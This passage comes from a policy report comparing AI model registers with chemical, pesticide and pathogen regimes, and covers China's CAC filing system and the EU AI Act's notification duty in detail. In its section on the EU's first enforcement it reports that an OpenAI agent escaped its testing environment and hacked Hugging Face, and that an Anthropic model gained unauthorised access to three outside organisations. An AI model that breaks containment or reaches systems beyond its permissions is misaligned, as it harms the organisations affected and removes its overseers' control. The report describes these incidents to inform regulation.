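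Officials can also miss an entire laboratory. In Reedley, California, a city code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse and found an illegal laboratory inside. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) covers the continuing case against its operator, who has been convicted. The CDC found no evidence of select agents there, though it did not test the samples, so the laboratory may never have been required to register. A frontier model register would likewise not cover a dangerous model below its compute threshold.

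*Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) notes that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it.

### Chemicals and "no data, no market"

Until 2007, European authorities generally had to show that an older chemical might be dangerous before they could demand tests. The EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) moved that burden to companies. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data. Without a registration, it may not sell the substance in the EU, a rule known as "no data, no market".

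The amount of data rises with the company's annual tonnage:

| Tonnes a year | Main information added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Identity, uses and basic tests, such as short-term toxicity to water fleas |
| 10 or more | A chemical safety assessment and a 28-day toxicity study |
| 100 or more | A 90-day toxicity study and tests for harm to developing embryos |
| 1,000 or more | Further reproductive studies and sometimes a cancer study |

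Companies can replace some of these tests with other evidence, such as results for a very similar chemical. REACH also requires special authorisation for some of the most dangerous substances and lets the EU restrict others throughout its territory.

Chemical registers use tonnage much as AI laws use training compute. Tonnage is easy to measure and gives a rough idea of how many people might be exposed, but a small amount of one chemical can be far more poisonous than a large amount of another. A model register could similarly require more from developers as training compute rises. A developer might file a short entry at 10^25 FLOP, add test results at 10^26 and allow an outside inspection at 10^27. This would spare smaller developers the longest forms while still registering their models.

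Many companies got their chemicals onto the market without all the required data. When a registration arrives, ECHA checks that the file is complete, but under REACH this first check does not cover the quality of the data. A company can pass by explaining why a test is unnecessary, even if the explanation is poor.

In 2015, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and Environment Agency published a review of more than 1,800 files on chemicals in the top tonnage band. About 58% failed at least one of the requirements examined. ECHA's checks in 2018 found important safety information missing from 211 of 286 files, or 74%. The ECHA figure probably overstates the problem across all chemicals, because the agency concentrates on files that look deficient or concern worrying substances. The German review is better evidence about high-volume chemicals, since it covered most of those registered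 at the time, though it examined only some of the requirements. Companies with missing studies had not met the burden of proof that REACH places on them, years after the 2010 deadline for registering most high-volume chemicals, though their chemicals were not necessarily dangerous.

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band. The EU raised the target to 20% in 2020, with deadlines in 2023 and 2027, and ECHA reported in early 2024 that it had met the first one. When ECHA finds a gap in a file, it sets a deadline for the missing information, and the company normally keeps selling the chemical in the meantime. National authorities decide on any penalty. FIFRA is stricter, because the EPA can demand more data about a pesticide already on sale and suspend its registration if the manufacturer fails to provide them.

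An AI developer could also fill in every section of a form with vague test results or weak reasons for skipping a test. With only a few dozen models on the register, officials could read every file rather than a fifth of them. Deciding what counts as an adequate answer would be harder than it is for chemicals, because toxicologists have internationally agreed methods for many of their tests, while McKernon and colleagues accepted that reliable tests for powerful AI capabilities did not yet exist. A three-year study of a chemical is still useful when it arrives, because the chemical can stay on the market for decades, but an AI developer may have replaced its model twice by then. A model register would therefore need deadlines of weeks, and registrations that lapse automatically if a developer misses them.

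### Physical goods and copyable software

Bringing a thousand tonnes of solvent into Europe takes lorries, drums and warehouses, which customs officers can inspect. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can be copied in less than two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. The copy works as well as the original. A cancelled pesticide eventually leaves the market if farmers are allowed to use up their stocks, but downloaded weights are not depleted by use.

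Detecting theft also requires different methods. A laboratory can compare the vials in its freezer with its inventory. The pathogen program received nine reports of losses in 2024. The laboratory recovered the material in one case, and the other eight were record-keeping problems. Pathogens are the closest of these goods to software, because someone can grow more from a tiny sample without taking a whole vial. When someone copies model weights, the original file stays in place, so counting files would not reveal the theft. The company has to monitor who opens the file and how much data leaves its network.

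A label can work for software in a limited way. A developer could calculate a hash, a short code derived from the whole weights file, and put it on the register. An inspector inside the company could then recalculate it to confirm that the model in use is the registered one. But changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, so someone could disguise a copied model with a few minutes of extra training. By contrast, a chemist can often still identify a pesticide after someone has diluted it or poured it into another bottle.

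A regulator can in some respects impose conditions on a model more easily than on a pesticide, as long as the developer keeps the weights. The maker of a weedkiller does not know which field it ends up on, and the EPA depends on thousands of dealers to check certificates. An AI company that runs its own model can require customers to log in, record what they ask and close accounts quickly. A regulator could require this as a condition of registration and inspect the company's records. Customers might still lie about who they are or resell their access, but the company would have a record to investigate.

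Most of that control ends when a developer publishes the model's weights. The only physical thing left to control is the hardware that runs the model. Serving a frontier model to many users takes many expensive chips, which officials can count and seize much as they would barrels of pesticide. It would be far harder to stop one person from running a downloaded model on a few rented machines.

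## China's filing system for generative AI

China's register of AI systems is the oldest large one in operation. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot or an image generator must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and polices what people post. The CAC had accepted 1,245 of these services by the end of October 2026. The Chinese word for the procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and the written rules describe little more than that. In practice, officials test public chatbots before launch, and a company has to keep adjusting its model until the officials are satisfied.

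### From news feeds to chatbots

China's register began in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees next. Providers had to file if their service had "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation, which can cover almost anything that lets a large audience read or share information. Within ten working days of starting the service, they had to report their name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study for the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that a deadline after launch fits a simple registration better than a licence.

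The 2022 rules gave the authorities 30 working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number. A company that obtained its number with false documents could lose it and, in serious cases, pay a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

In January 2023 the system expanded to "deep synthesis", AI that produces text, voices, music, pictures or virtual people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, explains that both the company that runs such a service and the company that supplies the technology must file. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its public app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses. The rules also required companies to watermark AI-generated content and keep out anything that harms the "nation's image", according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment.

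The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. Article 17 requires companies to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 procedure, but its wording does not make filing an application for permission.

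### What the first filings disclosed

The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that each public entry usually filled one page, with six short answers. The social network Weibo described how it ranks trending searches roughly as follows:

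score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + sharing popularity) × interaction rate

Someone who knew nothing about Weibo's algorithm could more or less have guessed this.

Companies gave the government more information than they made public, as Sheehan and Du found from screenshots in the register's user manual. A company had to name every dataset it had used to train the algorithm, including any it had built itself, and say where the data came from. It also had to state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Other pages of the form covered risks and how the company prevented them, but the manual did not show their contents. Officials did not appear to receive the algorithms or their code through the register, contrary to some reports at the time.

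Officials may not have understood everything they received. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC at a meeting. Sheehan and Du still thought the register was a useful start, because officials would learn from it what information they lacked and could add further demands to it. They compared it to China's early internet controls, which outsiders had dismissed as clumsy and which officials gradually tightened as they learned more.

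That was a good prediction, since within a year the CAC was testing chatbots directly. It has since added new kinds of service to the register. In September and October 2026, for example, it accepted three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. China's rules on humanlike AI services had taken effect only that July.

### Taking a chatbot through the process

Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds a chatbot that helps pupils with their homework. Anyone in China will be able to sign up, so the company has to file. It normally starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which dates from 2022. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that this step was relatively easy and largely a formality.

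A public chatbot then goes through a harder procedure, which lawyers call the large model filing. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial office of the CAC accounts for testing the chatbot before its release. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers said that outside agencies do the testing for the CAC, though they could not say which ones.

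Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the provincial office ran its own tests or only forwarded the documents to the national CAC in Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing.

Once the filing is complete, the company receives a number, which it must show prominently with the model's name in its app or on the product's details page. The number for Alibaba's Qwen model, ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, combines the province, the model's Chinese name and what appears to be a date. Provincial offices announce new filings, and the national CAC collects them in a central list.

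Another company might build a tutoring app that sends its pupils' questions to the Hangzhou chatbot. Because the chatbot's model is already on file, the app needs only a lighter registration with the local CAC office, which issues the app its own number. The company must display which model the app uses, along with the filing or registration number. A school could check that number before buying the app. This is close to the system of public identifiers that McKernon and colleagues proposed.

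Bit Wise reports that officials stay in contact with the company after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. Under the Interim Measures, officials can also inspect a service and require the company to explain the source and amount of its training data and how its algorithm works.

### What the chatbot has to pass

The self-assessment follows a technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial offences such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main numerical requirements are in the table below.

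| What the company checks | Minimum quantity | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 samples | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
| List of blocked keywords | 10,000 keywords | |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
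| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, which the chatbot has to discuss in a way officials accept. A company therefore cannot pass by blocking every question that mentions politics.

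The company writes its own question banks, so it could manipulate the results by training the chatbot on the questions in advance. The CAC's own tests reduce this problem, but the agency does not disclose its questions. All of the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to be the priority.

The list of 31 risks also has no separate category for help with biological weapons or for a model that escapes human control. These are among the main dangers that Western proposals to register frontier models are meant to address, so passing the Chinese test is weak evidence that a model is safe in those respects.

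A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the technical document in November 2025 and kept its main question-bank sizes and pass rates. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so companies are not formally required to follow it, but those that need a filing number have good reason to.

### Counts and waiting times

The latest totals come from *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which the CAC (国家网信办) issued on 20 November. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the 2024 totals are the 2025 totals minus the additions made in 2025.

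| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Local registrations grew faster, with 224 in September and October 2026. Filings are concentrated in a few places, and Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

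These totals do not show how many frontier models China has. Whether a service must be filed depends on who can use it, with no threshold for training compute, so a small model that writes greetings cards may need a filing number, as Qwen does. One model can also appear under several filings.

The CAC does not publish waiting times. Law firms often tell clients to allow three to six months, and longer if officials ask for changes. Apple may have waited almost 13 months for its AI service, Apple Intelligence. The service's filing number contains the digits 20250616, which may be the date the application entered the system, and the CAC dates the filing 8 July 2026.

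The public entries give the service, the company behind it, its location and the filing date, but not the model's size, training compute, test results or any changes that officials demanded. Researchers can use the list to count companies and see when they entered the market, but not to compare how capable or safe their models are.

### A notice that works as a permit

Scholars have disagreed about how strict the system is. Bit Wise compares two accounts. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan writes that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots. Zhang's description fits the ordinary algorithm filing, and perhaps also the local registration of apps, which may explain part of the disagreement.

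The large model filing is therefore a form of licensing for public chatbots. China made this change without writing it into Article 17. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

The CAC rarely has to reject a model, because a company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again. The company never formally fails, but it might stay in this cycle for a long time. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens, because the government publishes only successful filings. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, of which about 45% had a filing. Research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them. If none of those 60 had a filing, the share among the rest was about 56%. Some of the companies without a filing were probably waiting for one, while others may not have needed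 one or may have lost interest.

### Apple's Chinese partner

On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven generative AI services that run on phones, the first filings of this kind it had published, according to 财新网's *Apple智能等7款手机端侧模型完成备案 阿里千问将集成至国行苹果终端* (2026). *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* (李, 2026) reports that they cover phones from Apple, Huawei, OPPO, vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and ZTE, and that a subsidiary in Shanghai filed Apple's. The standard account for several years, that no foreign company had obtained a filing for a generative AI service, is therefore no longer true.

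Both foreign companies, Apple and Samsung, have Chinese AI partners. Apple uses Alibaba's Qwen. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a July 2026 digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that several of Samsung's top phones would carry a small model from ModelBest, a Chinese developer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no known filings. This does not prove that the CAC rejected them, since OpenAI and Anthropic choose not to serve users in China.

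*千问补课苹果AI* (零态LT, 2026), a column on the deal, describes three layers in Apple's AI features outside China. A 3-billion-parameter model on the phone handles simple tasks, Apple's servers handle harder ones, and OpenAI's ChatGPT answers the most complex requests. ChatGPT is unavailable in China, so Apple needed a partner with a powerful Chinese model to replace the last layer.

Apple could still choose among Chinese companies under the restrictions. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had talked to several before picking Alibaba. The column suggests that Apple preferred a partner that did not compete with it. Popularity is unlikely to explain the choice, since Alibaba's Qwen app had 167 million monthly users in June 2026, less than half as many as ByteDance's Doubao.

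The process continued after the CAC's filing. Phones sold in China need a network access licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. 凤凰网's *苹果iPhone 15 Pro及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that on 29 September the licence records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models gained three AI filing numbers. One was for Apple Intelligence and two were for Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Wanxiang. The records for the ordinary iPhone 15, which cannot run Apple Intelligence, did not change. Linking a model's number to a licence the product already needs makes it much harder for a large company to skip the filing.

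Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said in October that Apple Intelligence had been approved for China, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). "Approved" describes what happened more accurately than "filed". TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026) reports that Apple planned to begin testing with developers on 4 November and release the features more widely in December. Support for Apple's other devices would have to wait for further approvals.

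The Apple Intelligence filing covers use only on Apple's phones. This resembles a condition of registration, although it restricts the type of device rather than the customers or countries. A regulator could, for example, use the same field on the form to accept a model for hospitals but not for the general public.

### Models outside the system

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model far more powerful than any on the list and use it for its own research without filing it. The 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues has the same gap.

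A service offered only abroad is exempt too. Bit Wise suggests that some companies might launch overseas first while they wait for their Chinese filing. Chinese open-weight models can also be run abroad, whether or not their developers have filed a service in China.

Products for businesses are exempt if the public cannot use them, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpreted "public" fairly broadly and had included some products meant only for companies. Developers may still prefer to sell to businesses when they can, to avoid the burden of the tests.

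Many public products also break the rules. According to Merits & Tree's digest, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first stage of a 2026 campaign, over six times the number of services and apps on the two lists. The digest does not give the number that had skipped filing, and some had probably broken other rules. The CAC therefore has to look for offenders both on and off its register.

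### Registration at scale, and censorship

China's system shows that a government can process the filings, which critics of a Western register doubt. The CAC had 190 services on file in August 2024 and now has more than six times as many, and companies have kept launching new ones. A register of frontier models would need far fewer entries, since a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude almost everything on the Chinese list.

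The comparison is limited because the CAC already had provincial offices and long experience of supervising internet companies, whereas an American or European agency might have to hire its first testers. One lawyer told Bit Wise that even the CAC had trouble keeping up in 2024 and considered reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. That spring, it had relaxed its reviews of data exports, partly because it could not handle the applications. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline model filings and cut companies' costs. The later rise in filings could have come from more staff, faster tests or more lenient tests, and the published totals do not show which.

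The safety benefit to the public is also unclear. The CAC can stop a chatbot before launch, which most governments cannot do, but it has used that power mainly to control what chatbots say. The procedure that could delay a model for helping hackers can also delay one for talking frankly about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Companies have little reason to resist when they need the agency's filing number to start earning money.

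China censored the internet long before it registered algorithms, so the register did not create this aim. A government can also pressure AI companies without a register, but requiring acceptance before launch gives officials a convenient time to do it, because a delay is expensive for the company and the public has not yet seen the product.

The Chinese case is therefore a reasonable warning for people who, like McKernon and colleagues, want a register without licensing. China's written procedure did not mention a licence either, but officials turned filing into licensing by delaying acceptance. A law could make this harder by treating a complete filing as accepted after a fixed number of days, listing the only grounds for removal and requiring written reasons that a company can challenge in court. China's 2022 rules set a limit of 30 working days, but it has not prevented long waits for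 chatbots, because the tests take place in a separate procedure that the rules do not describe.

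## The European Union's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act also requires a notice instead of an application, but it covers far fewer models than China's system, and developers do not have to wait for an answer. The duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, such as help with chemical weapons or a loss of human control. Developers notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models.

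### When a developer must give notice

The legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's page *Article 52*, which has the text as amended in July 2026, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

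Developers usually know well ahead whether a model will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run. The European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier would cross 10^25 FLOP on about the fifteenth day of its 53-day training run. Its developer would know this from the training plan, so the notice would be due by the fourteenth day at the latest, and probably before training began. That is much earlier than in the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, where public release triggers registration.

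The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the test, and an estimate of training compute may be enough. The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, data and energy use, but the AI Office sees this only if it asks. Companies submit both notices and incident reports through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

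One notice can cover several products. Under the European Commission's rule, all versions that a developer derives from the same large pretraining run count as one model, even if the developer sells a later version under a new name. The Commission chose this rule because it could not find a good boundary between a small update and a new model.

Any model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rule, so a product launched today from an older training run may still be exempt. Outsiders often cannot tell, because companies rarely say which training run a product came from.

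### Contesting the classification, and designation

A developer can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, for example by showing that the model performs far below the leading ones. Citing safety measures will not generally work, because the Commission considers that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level without changing whether the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

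The developer has to comply while it waits for a decision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties start when the model meets the threshold and stop only when the developer hears that the Commission has accepted its arguments.

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, either when a developer has failed to give notice or when a model below 10^25 FLOP matches the leading models in capabilities or impact. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's size, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. After six months, a company that has new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

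*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document from early 2026 in which the Commission lowered the priority of further rules on the designation criteria. The Commission can still designate models under the existing criteria.

### The public list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears not to have published a list by early December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify began. No developer or official seems to have publicly named a notified model either.

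The AI Office must have some working record of its own, because companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions when it sent out its first requests in August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the public learns little from this. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

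The European duty may give the regulator good information about the largest models, but customers cannot help enforce it until the regulator publishes the list. A hospital in Lyon cannot check whether a model's developer has notified Brussels, whereas a school in China can look for a filing number before it buys a tutoring app.

### What a developer has to do

A company with a systemic-risk model must:

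- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and leaks

A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market. Developers of smaller open-source models can be exempt from this, but developers of systemic-risk models cannot.

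Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, or explain to the Commission why another method is adequate. Those that sign the safety chapter of the code send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. Officials probably learn much more from these reports than from the notices.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

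In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It could use this power to keep a model from some customers, but has not publicly done so. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, a recall would mostly mean switching off access in the EU, and the developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

### Notice without permission

A developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission to accept its notice. The safety duties apply to any model above the threshold, whether or not its developer has reported it. A developer that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine and a designation, but the missing notice does not by itself make the model unlawful for customers to use.

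The Act's closest thing to an entry requirement is that a foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative before releasing a model. This is an administrative step that doesn't test the model's safety. Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, so officials could try to stop a dangerous launch. They would have to single out that model, because the Act has no test that every systemic-risk model must pass before release.

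Unlike Chinese officials, the AI Office issues no filing number that it could withhold, so it would find it harder to turn notification into licensing. It does encourage developers to cooperate informally during training so that their models reach the market on time. A company might feel pressure to delay a launch to avoid a dispute with the office, but it could still choose to go ahead.

### The first months of enforcement

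The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that officials wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model, what access outside evaluators had to models, and how companies monitored use after release. She did not name the recipients and said some developers had received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

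More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none, although the Act requires one. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU gained access after a delay of about three months. The AI Office had the legal power to demand access only in the last few weeks of that period.

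The most serious inquiry concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

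The Commission confirmed those requests in November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says officials asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions.

There was no public fine, restriction or recall by early December, which is unsurprising after four months. But the inquiry shows that a notice of a model's existence was a small part of what officials needed. To find out what had happened during testing, they relied on incident reports and compulsory questions. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had itself notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act.

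### Models in testing and internal use

It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this exemption means the Act does not cover testing.

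The Commission treats all versions from one pretraining run as the same model. If the escaped agent ran on a new version of a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could therefore reply that the model had left the research stage long before. That reply would be much weaker if the model came from a new training run and had never been released. The Commission's guidance is not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

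Internal use raises a similar problem. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least when the model is essential for a product or service the company provides to others in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in France might qualify, but a more dangerous model that only proves theorems for the company's mathematicians probably would not.

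The European duty therefore goes further than the Chinese rules or the 2024 design, which cover only services and models for the public. A developer could still argue that it does not have to give notice of a powerful model it plans to keep for research. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may be its best way to learn about such a model.

### The separate database for high-risk systems

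The AI Act also creates a public EU database of high-risk AI systems, separate from the list of systemic-risk models. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing or border control. A provider must register its system in the database before putting it on the market.

If a company in Milan used an American developer's frontier model to build software that ranks job applicants, it would register the software in the database because recruitment is a sensitive use. The American developer would separately notify the Commission of its model because of the amount of compute used to train it. The database entry would record one use of the model, but not the model itself.

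The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules before most of them had taken effect. Systems in the listed sensitive areas now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The law did not postpone the duty to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models.

The Commission had also proposed reducing registration requirements for systems that operate in a sensitive area but perform a task that is not high-risk, such as reformatting job applications. Its July announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives the new dates but does not mention a change to registration.

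### How many models cross the threshold

The EU meant the 10^25 FLOP threshold to pick out the most advanced models, but the threshold is fixed and training runs keep growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above it by June 2025. It also estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had passed 10^26 FLOP. The model count is cumulative, so it must be higher in late 2026. Both figures are partly guesswork, since many developers do not publish their compute.

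Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 |

Even a list of 300 models would be manageable, since China had more than four times as many services on file in October 2026. But many of the models would be well behind the frontier, and their developers would have to either carry out the full safety duties or spend time contesting them. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would include a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

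A moving threshold fits the Act's test better than a fixed one, because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones. Companies would find it harder to plan for, since a rival's huge training run could change their duties. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology changes, but its guidance still uses 10^25 floating-point operations.

### The one-third rule for modified models

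Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it changes the model significantly. As a guide, the Commission suggests counting a change as significant if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than enough to make a model trained from scratch notifiable.

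If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. In this example, a company in this position faces a much stricter limit than one that knows the original figure.

The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the limit today and expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. The rule spares thousands of small firms paperwork. It also assumes that greatly changing what a model can do takes a lot of computation, but often it doesn't.

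### Capability from other sources

The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025. It built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. By DeepSeek's figures, this took about 5% as much chip time as training V3.

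On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, V3 scored 39% and R1 scored 80%, about level with OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time. R1 was therefore near the frontier in mathematics but was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would have had to designate it to bring it under the systemic-risk rules.

The Commission's decision to count the compute used in later training now looks wiser than leaving it out. In 2025 xAI said that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining, far above the 1% that Heim and Koessler had considered usual for later training. Total training compute still does not measure how much ability a developer got from each operation. Epoch AI estimated, for instance, that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model.

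Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is even harder for a compute rule to handle. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model scored 73% on the same contest, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 64%.

Alibaba's original model took about 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit under the one-third rule was about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If each example was 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek went through the set three times, which is probably generous, the extra training would have taken 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^10) = 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.4% of the limit.

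The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training examples but not the computation used to train the stronger model that generated them, even though most of the ability a new model gains from the examples comes from that earlier training. Counting it would create other problems, because a small company might not know the figure and thousands of minor models could end up with huge totals.

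A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it work longer on each question. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88% when it used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so a regulator who knew only that figure could not have predicted the difference. Users with large budgets may get better results from a model than the tests in its file show.

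These examples come mostly from mathematics and puzzles, where a computer can easily check the answers. They do not show that a small model can match a large one at everything, and large models tend to retain more factual knowledge. Still, a low compute figure is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

### Compute as a first filter, and the alternatives

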